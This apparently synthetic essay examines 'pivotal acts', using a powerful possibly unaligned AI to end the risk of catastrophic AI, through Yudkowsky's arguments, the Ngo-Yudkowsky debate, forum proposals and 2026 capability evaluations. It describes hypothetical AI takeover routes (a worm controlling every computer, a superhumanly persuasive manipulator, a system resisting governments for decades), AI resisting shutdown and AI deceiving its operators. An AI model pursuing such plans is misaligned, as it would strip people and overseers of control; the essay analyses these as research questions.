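# Pivotal acts: using a powerful AI that may not be aligned to prevent catastrophe

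## What is a pivotal act, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. In most discussions it means using a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) to end the danger that somebody will build a destructive one. The idea grew out of the problem that making one AI safe does not stop other people from building a dangerous one. Even if a careful laboratory builds a powerful AI and makes it safe, a less careful group with similar computers and knowledge could build a lethal system a year or two later that kills everyone. The danger lasts as long as anyone is able to make that mistake.

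In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. He doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures, so they are best read as a guess. The broader claim that others would catch up is easier to defend. An analyst writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judges that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones built an AI that surpassed people in every field. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on resigning that even developers who worry about the technology fear slowing down because competitors could pull ahead.

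The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could still build an AI that destroys humanity. (*Acute Risk Period*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, uses a wider definition that also includes nuclear war.) MIRI (2017) built its strategy around ending this period. Working backwards from a good long-run future, its staff reasoned that nobody yet knows what such a future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to find out. Irreversible choices made under time pressure will probably be disastrous, and the pressure will last until the acute risk is over. On this view, whoever ends the acute risk period only has to secure enough time for others to work out what a good future looks like, rather than bring it about themselves.

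### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields, and adds that its arrival "is not a given". Superintelligence may follow soon after AGI. The usual reason, given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is that an AGI able to automate AI research could speed up the building of its successors and open a sudden gap in capability. Yudkowsky mostly uses "AGI" for everything from the human level upwards.

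*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an AI as aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. In this report, it must also do so reliably and without side effects that its operators would reject. An AI is unaligned if nobody has achieved this, or if nobody can show that they have. An unaligned AI need not be hostile and may even be harmless, but its operators have no good grounds for relying on that. An aligned AI need not be morally perfect. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making it less than certain that everyone dies.

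An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. The first term describes how a system chooses its outputs and the second describes what kind of outputs it can give, so an oracle is also an agent if it chooses its answers to influence what readers do. Such an oracle is dangerous if its aims differ from its readers' aims. A predictor is an oracle trained only to output what an observer would probably see, given what observers have seen so far. A weather model is a simple example, since it doesn't choose its forecasts to influence what people do.

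### A guarded definition

In *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky's definition includes "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Most good deeds have effects that fade or are overwhelmed by other events, so almost the only human actions that still matter after a billion years are those that decide whether humanity, or something it would value, has a future at all. Ending the acute risk period qualifies because everything afterwards depends on it. Curing cancer would do huge good for the people alive, but it doesn't qualify because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

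The same list of events that fall short includes making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The second example has become less hypothetical. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he has found a proof with the help of the company's Claude chatbot, though the claim remained unverified. If the proof holds, mathematicians will have one of their great prizes, and the laboratories will be in the same race as before. (One could object that an AI able to help find such a proof is itself big news for the race. That is a point about the AI, though, and the proof adds nothing to it.)

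Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he defines it narrowly on purpose and asks people not to widen it. He expected people to try, because when a debate shows that an event matters less than its supporters thought, they are tempted to reply that it could still be "relevant" by some longer route. He imagines a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants would rather write papers they know they can finish, such as one on unemployment among truck drivers after robotic vehicles arrive. An applicant who is asked what this has to do with extinction can answer that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an arms race. Each link is possible, but the paper is only one tiny influence among thousands on relations between states.

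Yudkowsky tests such arguments by checking whether the act is just one of many inputs into a large pool of good things. Truck drivers' jobs are one input into world growth, and a machine that proves theorems is one input into mathematics, some of which may one day help with alignment. An act is a better candidate for being pivotal when it supplies something that would otherwise be wholly absent. Without that restriction, he argues, people looking for the most valuable work will choose whatever academics would have done anyway, and the funder's money will change very little. He grants that nobody would need a guarded word if they could calculate how much each project adds to the chance of a good outcome. But he doubts that anyone can, so people have to rely on judgement, which the temptation corrupts.

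### Dealing from the deck

Arbital uses a card game to illustrate the difference between a pivotal change and a merely welcome one. The deck has a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards, which stand for the lesser AI systems that companies will build, such as chess programs, voice assistants and trading software. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well for humanity, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace of either colour comes up or a special card stops the game.

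If the deck holds one red ace and nine black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is one in ten, because each ace is equally likely to come up first. The number of ordinary cards doesn't change this. With 110 of them in the deck, an average of ten come up before the first ace; with 220, twenty do. So the argument that companies want voice assistants rather than general AI, even if true for now, is only about how many ordinary cards come before the first ace, and doesn't change the chance that it is red.

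On Yudkowsky's account, a card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues and could still end badly. This card stands for the hoped-for result of running copies of human researchers at great speed. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the players face much the same game as before. The distinction marks the point at which people should change their whole strategy, not whether an act is worth doing, since even a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of human survival is enormously valuable. Yudkowsky doesn't specify where that point lies between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, and he treats some cases as borderline, such as a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies.

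### How the word changed

"Pivotal" originally covered any event, good or bad, that would matter greatly in a billion years, and the listed examples included an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This caused confusion when people asked how hard a pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor changed the Arbital entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers already used the term. Since then, "pivotal act" has referred only to good events. Bad ones are called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Permanently preventing superintelligence would fall under this broader term, since the resulting future might be safe or badly diminished.

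People came to use the term more loosely than its definition allows. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on LessWrong, Raemon (2022) recalls that the term had been on Arbital since 2015, but that he began to hear it only in 2020, and that it spread quickly once MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. He thought most people had picked it up "via context-clues" without reading the definition, and were using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A delay alone postpones the danger without removing it. One reply to the post added that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using the extra time, such as alignment research that would finish within it and make AGI safe. Raemon answered that the people he had in mind had no such plan, and seemed surprised to learn that they needed one.

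Other readers doubted that the word's meaning was worth protecting. One objected that it imposes an artificial break on a continuous range of actions, and that many small changes can add up. The deck example partly supports this, since eighty cards worth one percentage point each would also take the aces from 10% red to 90%. Raemon replied that vaguely helpful plans may never add up to leaving the acute risk period, however many there are, and that somebody has to check. Both can be right, because small changes may be enough if their combined effect is large enough.

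Meanwhile, a narrower and more alarming meaning had become popular. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes acquaintances who argue, sometimes jokingly, that the best way to reduce the risk is for one team with an aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if without violence. Critch thinks their arguments are flawed. But the forcible shutdown he describes is only one candidate for a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, and it might not qualify. If the rival projects started again six months later, the shutdown would have made no lasting difference.

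In *Pivotal Acts Might Not Be What You Think They Are*, Mayer (2023) writes that a global institution would count as a pivotal act if it regulated AI well enough to keep anyone from building a misaligned AGI. Eating ten bananas in a minute would also count if it somehow had the same effect. He concedes that every pivotal act he knows of results in some structure with a great deal of control over what people can build, even if that control is spread across many people. When a commenter objected that the word "act" implies a single dramatic deed, Mayer replied that one can always give a series of steps one name and call it an action. This is true, but it removes most of the meaning of "act". The strict sense of the term then specifies only the result, and leaves open who should bring it about, how quickly, and whether by force.

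### The argument to test

An argument in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* has given the subject a bad reputation, even among people who accept the strict definition. The argument starts from the opening problem and ends in a dilemma.

The argument begins with the claim that somebody must perform a pivotal act, because building a safe but weak system would not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. If all the leading developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay the day when smaller groups could do the same damage, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

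Yudkowsky then claims that a pivotal act requires a powerful AI. If people could do it themselves or with a weak AI, they could do it today without waiting for AGI. Some have hoped for a weak pivotal act, one that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. He thinks nobody has found one because none exists.

The last premise is that great capability without alignment is deadly. A system powerful enough to stop every rival could also kill everyone, and only its design keeps it from doing so. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown. Nobody can learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

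These claims imply that humanity needs help from a machine it does not know how to make safe, before a less careful group builds a similar one. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute a premise. Many institutions acting over years might be able to end the acute risk period without a single decisive act. The capability required might be smaller than Yudkowsky thinks. It might also not require an agent. People might accept from an unaligned oracle only the answers they can check, or they might use a predictor with no goals to generate what well-meaning experts would go on to write.

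## What would an AI system have to be able to do?

How capable the AI must be depends on what its operators want it to do, and the debate has mostly relied on two examples. One is an AI that destroys the chips other people would need to build a dangerous system. The other is an AI that gives a small group of researchers thousands of years to think while one year passes for everyone else.

### Melting every GPU

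Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, in *AGI Ruin*, is to burn all graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. An AGI would do this with nanotechnology, here meaning molecular-scale machines that would spread across the world to find and burn the chips.

He doesn't advocate burning all GPUs. The machines would have to find their targets in homes, offices and data centres everywhere, and he thinks it would be needlessly hard to align an AI for a task in such a complicated environment. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose in politics without losing their audience, and he can truthfully say that he isn't proposing this one. He does think the task is a "mild overestimate" of the power it would take to stop anyone else from destroying the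 world six months or three years later.

Yudkowsky tests proposed alignment methods by asking how they would help with a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many fail because they suit only systems far too weak to do that. But the test depends on his estimate that the example only mildly overstates the capability a pivotal act needs, and he gives no calculation to support it. If somebody found a pivotal act that took a hundredth of the capability, a method could fail the GPU test and still be good enough.

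### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think as that person would. In the example on Arbital, an AI can build molecular nanotechnology, but its designers have prevented it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. It works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then run copies of 50 researchers, each thinking 10,000 times faster than a biological human.

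In one calendar year each copy does 10,000 years of work, so the 50 copies together do 500,000 researcher-years. A laboratory could get the same total by hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for a year, but they would have only that year to build on each other's results. The copies would have 10,000 years to do so, which matters a great deal if each idea depends on an earlier one. Even a six-month lead over a rival would give the copies 5,000 years to work.

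The alignment problem might still be unsolved at the end of that time, as Yudkowsky grants. The researchers would have to wait for everything that happens in the outside world. For them, a week-long laboratory experiment would last about 190 years, and a three-month training run of a large model would last 2,500. So the speed-up would help much more if researchers can solve alignment by thinking and running small simulations than if they need to build large models and see what goes wrong.

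Scanning 50 brains would not stop rival projects from continuing in the meantime. The copies could spend some of their time watching those projects and intervening before one became dangerous, which would do far less damage than melting chips worldwide.

Somebody also has to choose the 50 people to upload. In the comments on *Pivotal Acts Might Not Be What You Think They Are*, a reader doubted that an arbitrary person would be wise enough to handle the situation, and Mayer answered that there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading. He also worried that a single copy might go insane from loneliness because everybody outside would seem almost frozen, though a group running at the same speed would at least have each other for company.

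The two acts make different demands:

| Ability | Melting every GPU | Emulating 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Physics and chemistry of molecular machines | The same, plus enough neuroscience to know what a copy of a brain must preserve |
| Engineering | Machines that work reliably in almost any surroundings | A brain scanner, and computers that can run 50 brains at 10,000 times normal speed |
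| Planning | Finding nearly every GPU on Earth without harming people | Getting the device right without test emulations |
| Acting against opposition | Resisting owners and governments that try to save their chips | Little at first, but more if the researchers move against rivals |

Emulation requires less fighting than the other example, but probably more science. Both depend on technology far beyond what engineers can build today, so either would require a system that can do original research well above the level of the best human teams.

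### Is there a weak pivotal act?

Yudkowsky claims that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would require an AI that is too weak to do serious harm but can still keep every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, which people must be unable to do without it.

He thinks these conditions conflict because a group that wants to stop other developers has to beat opponents who are about as capable as it is and don't want it to succeed. If the group can't find a way to win, it needs a system that can find strategies the group could not have thought of. A system that can outthink capable opponents in the real world is no longer too weak to be dangerous. As a contrast, he imagines people using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He thinks this might improve public debate, but a rival laboratory would still destroy the world six months later.

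He also argues from how developers train AI. A model usually learns a task by failing at it many times, but nobody can let one fail a million times at building nanotechnology or disabling the world's chips. It would have to practise on something cheap and safe and then succeed at something very different, which requires general ability.

However, a system can have superhuman abilities without being dangerous, as chess programs that beat every human player show. The claim therefore needs a further premise, that the superhuman abilities a pivotal act requires can't be separated from dangerous ones. Yudkowsky argues that good methods for solving one problem also solve similar problems, so nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. This is convincing for cars, but less obviously true of designing molecules and deceiving people, which draw on quite different knowledge.

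Specific proposals are a better test than the general argument. *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests three systems that would each be exceptionally good at one thing and otherwise as limited as GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI:

- The Perfect Creator controls nanotechnology that can take apart anything in a given area and turn it into something else. Its operator would dismantle every AI laboratory on Earth and then spend centuries putting together a team to solve alignment. The post rates the chance of building it as very low.
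- The Perfect Virus is a computer worm under the control of an AI that grows more capable with each machine it infects. Security teams can't keep up, and its operator ends up controlling every computer in the world. The post gives this a medium chance.
- The Perfect Manipulator writes text so persuasive that it could convince the whole world of the importance of alignment. This too gets a medium chance.

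One commenter replied that "in all three cases, the AI you're asking for is a superintelligent AGI". Each AI would have to solve a wide range of practical problems while consistently pursuing one aim. GPT-3, by contrast, keeps no memory between uses and has no lasting aim. Another commenter expected somebody to build a general system before any of these specialists, and added that a specialist would need good values anyway to keep it from killing its operators. The proposer answered that narrow systems sometimes come first, as when AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, preceded MuZero, which learned several games. By the end of the exchange, though, the proposer granted that a narrow superintelligence probably can't exist.

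The commenters are clearly right about the Creator, which is a more ambitious version of the GPU example. The Virus might begin as a weak AI, but it would have to become stronger to do its job. That job looks narrower because it involves only computers, but the Virus has to defeat every security team in the world while they study it and change their defences, and its controller is supposed to become smarter as it spreads.

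The Manipulator comes closest to being narrow, since it only writes. But persuading everyone that alignment matters would not teach them how to align an AI, or stop a developer who wrongly believes his AI is already aligned. Mayer imagines something stronger, an article so clear and so widely read that its readers could hardly build a misaligned AGI by accident. He told a commenter that this would be a pivotal act if it reached everyone who might make that mistake, now or in the future, and if none of them wanted to build a misaligned AGI on purpose. The article's author would first have to understand alignment far better than anyone does today.

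Another LessWrong post, *Is this a weak pivotal act*, suggests nanobots that eat only "evil AGIs". Other laboratories might welcome the nanobots, which would let them build whatever they liked without fear of a fatal mistake. "Weak" describes the AI, not the act, so the two possible disqualifications the post raises, that the act is too active or that it is illegal, don't matter. An AI would need much the same engineering ability to make these nanobots as to melt GPUs. It would also need a reliable way to tell a hostile AGI from a harmless one, and people who could do that would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

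Each of the four suggestions from a web forum fails for one of two reasons. Either the AI turns out to need broad abilities, or the act leaves other developers free to carry on. Four failures don't prove that nothing better exists.

### The effect has to last

Some people describe the GPU example as melting all the GPUs and then shutting down. A commenter on Mayer's post liked this version because an AI with one limited task should be easier to build than one with an open-ended goal. Another commenter replied that it wouldn't count as a pivotal act, because people would build more GPUs. The system would have to keep melting them until the world was in a better position. It would also have to deal with billions of people who had been using those chips and wanted them back. Either governments would have to support it, or it would have to be very hard to stop.

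However, it must still be possible to stop the system. Once people know how to build aligned AI, they will want to use their computers again, and the same commenter warned that humanity would lose most of the value of its future if nobody could ever switch the system off. The operators therefore need a system that can resist every government on Earth for perhaps decades and then yield to the right people at the right time, which is much harder than destroying a great many chips once.

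Government support would make the task easier, but it is hard to get and could fade. One commenter described an AI that tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing thousands or even millions of people, after which the major powers ban further development and enforce the ban by military force. He was not recommending this, and called it an incredibly dumb idea. Mayer doubted that governments would react this way, and put the chance of a lasting ban at probably less than 10%. He thought they might conclude that others were rushing ahead carelessly and that they could do better themselves.

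Cederborg (2024) argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* that even if the effect on rivals lasts, the winners might still have little time, because some of the pressure comes from inside their own project. The extra time is supposed to be for choosing a good alignment target, which is the goal that designers plan to give a powerful AI that will then act on the world without waiting for their instructions.

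Cederborg makes the scenario as favourable as possible. A group of people have been using a technique to make themselves smarter, and only a quarter of them receive each new version in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane and permanently removes all danger from rival projects. It will launch the final AI if a majority votes for it, and a majority can take away the vote of anyone the technique has damaged. They plan to study the alignment target for as long as they need.

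Then the newest and cleverest members realise that the latest version has changed their values. They will lose their votes, and any say in the final AI, if the others find out. So they have a strong reason to get it launched quickly, even though its alignment target might contain a mistake nobody has noticed. They may well succeed, because they are probably the most persuasive people in the group. They could be good at building such an AI without being good at spotting flaws in its goal, which Cederborg regards as a separate skill. One well-known proposal for an alignment target gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the flaw went unnoticed for years.

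In a second case, which doesn't depend on a secret, an ordinary population must approve the launch by a two-thirds majority, and the side that has those votes is shrinking every year. That side has a reason to approve the launch while it still has enough votes.

Cederborg concedes that every added detail makes the uploading scenario less likely. The scenario does show that stopping all rivals does not guarantee a long period of calm study, but it can't establish how often such pressure would arise. The 50 emulated researchers look particularly vulnerable, since their values might change a great deal over 10,000 years, which is longer than recorded history. Outside supervision would also be difficult, because the researchers would live another 18 years while a supervisor was home for sixteen hours.

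An AI that can stop every rival might also have to keep order among its own operators so that they don't rush the most important decision.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

Current AI systems have come closest to meeting these requirements in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

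The models had to gain control of the company's research systems without being told how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. This is planning over many steps. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

This is still far short of the Perfect Virus. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error let them reach internal systems they shouldn't have had access to. Automated protection was running, but no security team was trying to remove them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, said the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated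 network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

An outside test on real software and hardware showed a similar mix of rapid progress and clear limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber danger, according to the company's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

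Even a much better hacking system might not give its owner a lasting advantage. Haigh, whom Help Net Security also quotes, expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail the best models by four to six months. A group trying to hold back every rival with cyberattacks would soon face rivals and defenders with similar tools.

The emulation example depends most on the ability to do research, and AI has begun to help substantially with that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%). Part of the rise may have come from OpenAI's staff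 changing which tasks they handed over as the agents improved.

According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI researchers credited humans with most of the key ideas behind the two Astra models, though some said they had worked out particular solutions jointly with an agent. The researchers thought they were better than AI at choosing which directions to pursue, but one was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

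The best evidence of AI's effect on a whole company comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. If the estimate is right, Anthropic makes two years of progress in one year, whereas the emulated researchers would get 10,000 years of thought in the same time.

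A pivotal act would also be a very long project. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart showed this length doubling about every four months. At that rate, the time horizon would take about four years to grow from four hours to around 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work.

The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But successive tenfold increases in task length needn't be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from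 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A bigger question is whether the benchmark tasks represent real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the charts predict, and that the gap is widening. The benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR has been adding messier ones, and it titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers to use, the researchers judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

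These results do not amount to a pivotal capability. AI systems can now plan and carry out an attack on a small network, and they can speed up work in a laboratory that people still direct. They have not shown that they can overcome determined opponents across the world, or choose the right direction for years of research without anyone correcting them. The results also don't cover molecular machines or brain scanning, where a system would have to learn from slow physical experiments instead of from code that a computer can check in seconds.

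## Why is the attempt dangerous if the system is not aligned?

Capability alone doesn't make a system dangerous, so the argument has to get from what an AI capable of a pivotal act could do to what it might actually do. It has four premises:

1. A pivotal act requires a search through possible plans for one that changes the world in a particular way, even if people resist it.
2. Most plans that would work, whatever their goal, include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
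3. A system that can find such plans for its operators can also use them for ends that nobody intended, and nobody knows how to make sure that it won't.
4. Nobody can rehearse the first real use, and a bad enough mistake would leave no one to try again.

Premise 1 follows from the claim that people can't find a plan themselves. Premise 2 is about the world rather than the psychology of machines. In a September 2021 online debate with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind and emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If that output would also cause nanomachines to kill the machine's makers, the machine will emit it, even though it doesn't hate them.

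A chess program can win without acquiring anything, so premise 2 does not hold for every task. It is most plausible for long tasks that other people want to stop, such as a pivotal act, because a system carrying one out must keep running until it finishes and could use more money, computers and allies.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, explained why it is hard to get only the useful part of this behaviour. He imagined a plan for running a start-up that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. It must include ways to deal with whatever goes wrong, including very good methods for finding competitors' weak points and putting pressure on them, so it is alarming no matter who or what wrote it. The operators of a pivotal AI want a plan that can overcome every obstacle except their own decision to stop it or change its aim. But a plan that is good at staying on course will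 tend to overcome that obstacle too. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown.

The argument depends most on premise 3, although Yudkowsky asks people who summarise the conversation not to present any of his points as the main one. Plans that could change the world might sit in a library for years without hurting anybody, and the lack of a rehearsal matters only if there is some reason to expect a mistake. Premise 3 gives that reason, which is that the system's skill at planning may end up serving the wrong goal. Someone who thinks that training usually gives an AI roughly the goals its developers wanted can accept the other three premises and still expect the attempt to go well.

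### Would it help if the AI only wrote plans?

Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very difficult. He hoped nobody would have to, because less dangerous systems might do most of the work first. He argued that people are good at seeking power for reasons that needn't apply to AI. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and lived in groups that rewarded power-seeking. Genes also carry so little knowledge that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favours people who can learn new tasks. A neural network trained on mathematics or science is under much less of these pressures.

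Ngo expected AI systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much worse at pursuing large goals over a long time. He thought GPT-3 was some evidence for this, since it could do a number of reasoning tasks but became incoherent when it ran for long.

He then suggested a system that makes much better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If an AI designs a molecular machine, the laboratory makes the same thing whether the AI sends it the DNA sequence directly or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email. In Yudkowsky's view, "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once the search is strong enough, no matter who carries out the resulting plan.

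Ngo refined the proposal to a system that is given a goal and a situation, which may be imaginary, and describes a plan for getting from the situation to the goal. The system has to reason about how to achieve the goal, but it doesn't choose its answer in order to achieve anything. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner makes sense and would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that training would produce one, because developers who rewarded good plans for imaginary situations might get a system that also cared about the real one. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might also do so in reality. He added that a single line of code could turn the planner into an agent, by giving it the real world as its situation and carrying out the plan it wrote.

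Ngo's last suggestion was to train the system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished a thought about killing them.

He also didn't think a plan was safe just because it was short and left the details to people. He could easily write a program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which would be safe but useless. If a short plan could save the world, he wanted to know why nobody had already thought of it. Presumably, finding it would take a deep understanding of how the world responds to different actions, which is the ability he was worried about.

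Yudkowsky is right that a plan doesn't become harmless because a person carries it out, but his reply conflates two risks. People may misjudge what a powerful plan will do, as they might with instructions for making an explosive, or the system may have chosen the plan to mislead them. Any plan strong enough to be pivotal carries the risk of misjudgement. Ngo's planner would avoid the risk of deception if developers could build the planner as he described.

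Ngo pointed out that if people train the planner by rating its plans, it may learn to write plans that get high ratings, which are not always good plans. The planner's safety therefore depends on its training, and neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky described a training method that would reliably make it safe.

### What could narrower systems achieve?

Yudkowsky's objections would matter much less if a weaker system were enough. He told Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof of one theorem would save the world, he would immediately make that his line of research. A system might find the proof by combining a huge memory for mathematical patterns with a deep search, without learning to think about people. He thought such a system would probably be safe at the level of a "village idiot", but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would end the acute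 risk period.

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo expected narrow AI, which is good at only a limited range of things, to become better at scientific research than people near the bottom of the human range before anyone built AGI (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He argued that because those people are still generally intelligent and have brains very similar to Einstein's, it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI passed them and then stopped in the small gap before Einstein.

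Yudkowsky replied that narrow AI would probably stop below the whole range of human ability. He distinguished science from writing that sounds scientific, which he thought many universities already produced in bulk without making much progress. He said a later version of GPT might debate an economics professor competently by repeating points it had read on the internet, but it still couldn't do science, just as a very good memory wouldn't enable a person to do science.

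They used nanotechnology as a test case. Yudkowsky thought that inventing it would require throwing out old generalisations, finding new ways to represent the questions, and working out which questions to ask. The system would have to do this in fields where it couldn't easily practise. He asked how a system with such abilities could fail to notice that the world contains people, or the system itself.

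AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did only a small part of this work because it couldn't invent the concepts nanotechnology would need. Ngo found this argument fairly persuasive, but still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get more work out of narrow systems.

They also disagreed about how discoveries happen. Ngo said that scientists might have to choose and test hypotheses with a goal in mind, or they might depend on flashes of insight that come from matching patterns and have little to do with practical consequences. The second kind of science would be much safer to automate. Yudkowsky said flatly that the first account is true and the second false, because insights come to people whose past successes and failures have taught them where to look. Ngo thought this was probably true of human scientists but wasn't sure it had to be true of AI, since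 evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions more broadly whether very capable AI must resemble a single agent with a goal. He observes that researchers took that picture from an idealised model of human decision makers, and that AI might instead provide general intelligence as a comprehensive set of services. This would help Ngo's case if the services could do the necessary research without anyone having to combine them into one long-term planner.

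Events since then have partly supported Ngo. He predicted that AI could do mathematics "shallowly", the way it plays Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, but he mostly doubted that a GPT-5 with more layers and more training would write correct science papers. AI agents at OpenAI now do some of its research without taking over the world, although people still supply most of the key ideas.

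Yudkowsky had already said, however, that if an AI learned to do real science, its developers had probably trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". Today's agents plan over many steps, so their usefulness doesn't show that they are the safe kind of system Ngo had in mind.

At the end of the second conversation, Soares identified two disagreements, one over whether AI systems will acquire a deep, general ability that quickly makes them frightening, and the other over how easily politics or less frightening AI could end the acute risk period before then. Ngo had suggested using AI to monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could cooperate without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. He had also suggested finding arguments or demonstrations strong enough to scare world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky considered the monitoring politically unrealistic.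 He took the second idea to mean superhuman manipulation, which he called just about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. Ngo hadn't yet worked out plans he wanted to defend in detail.

### Giving the AI one limited task

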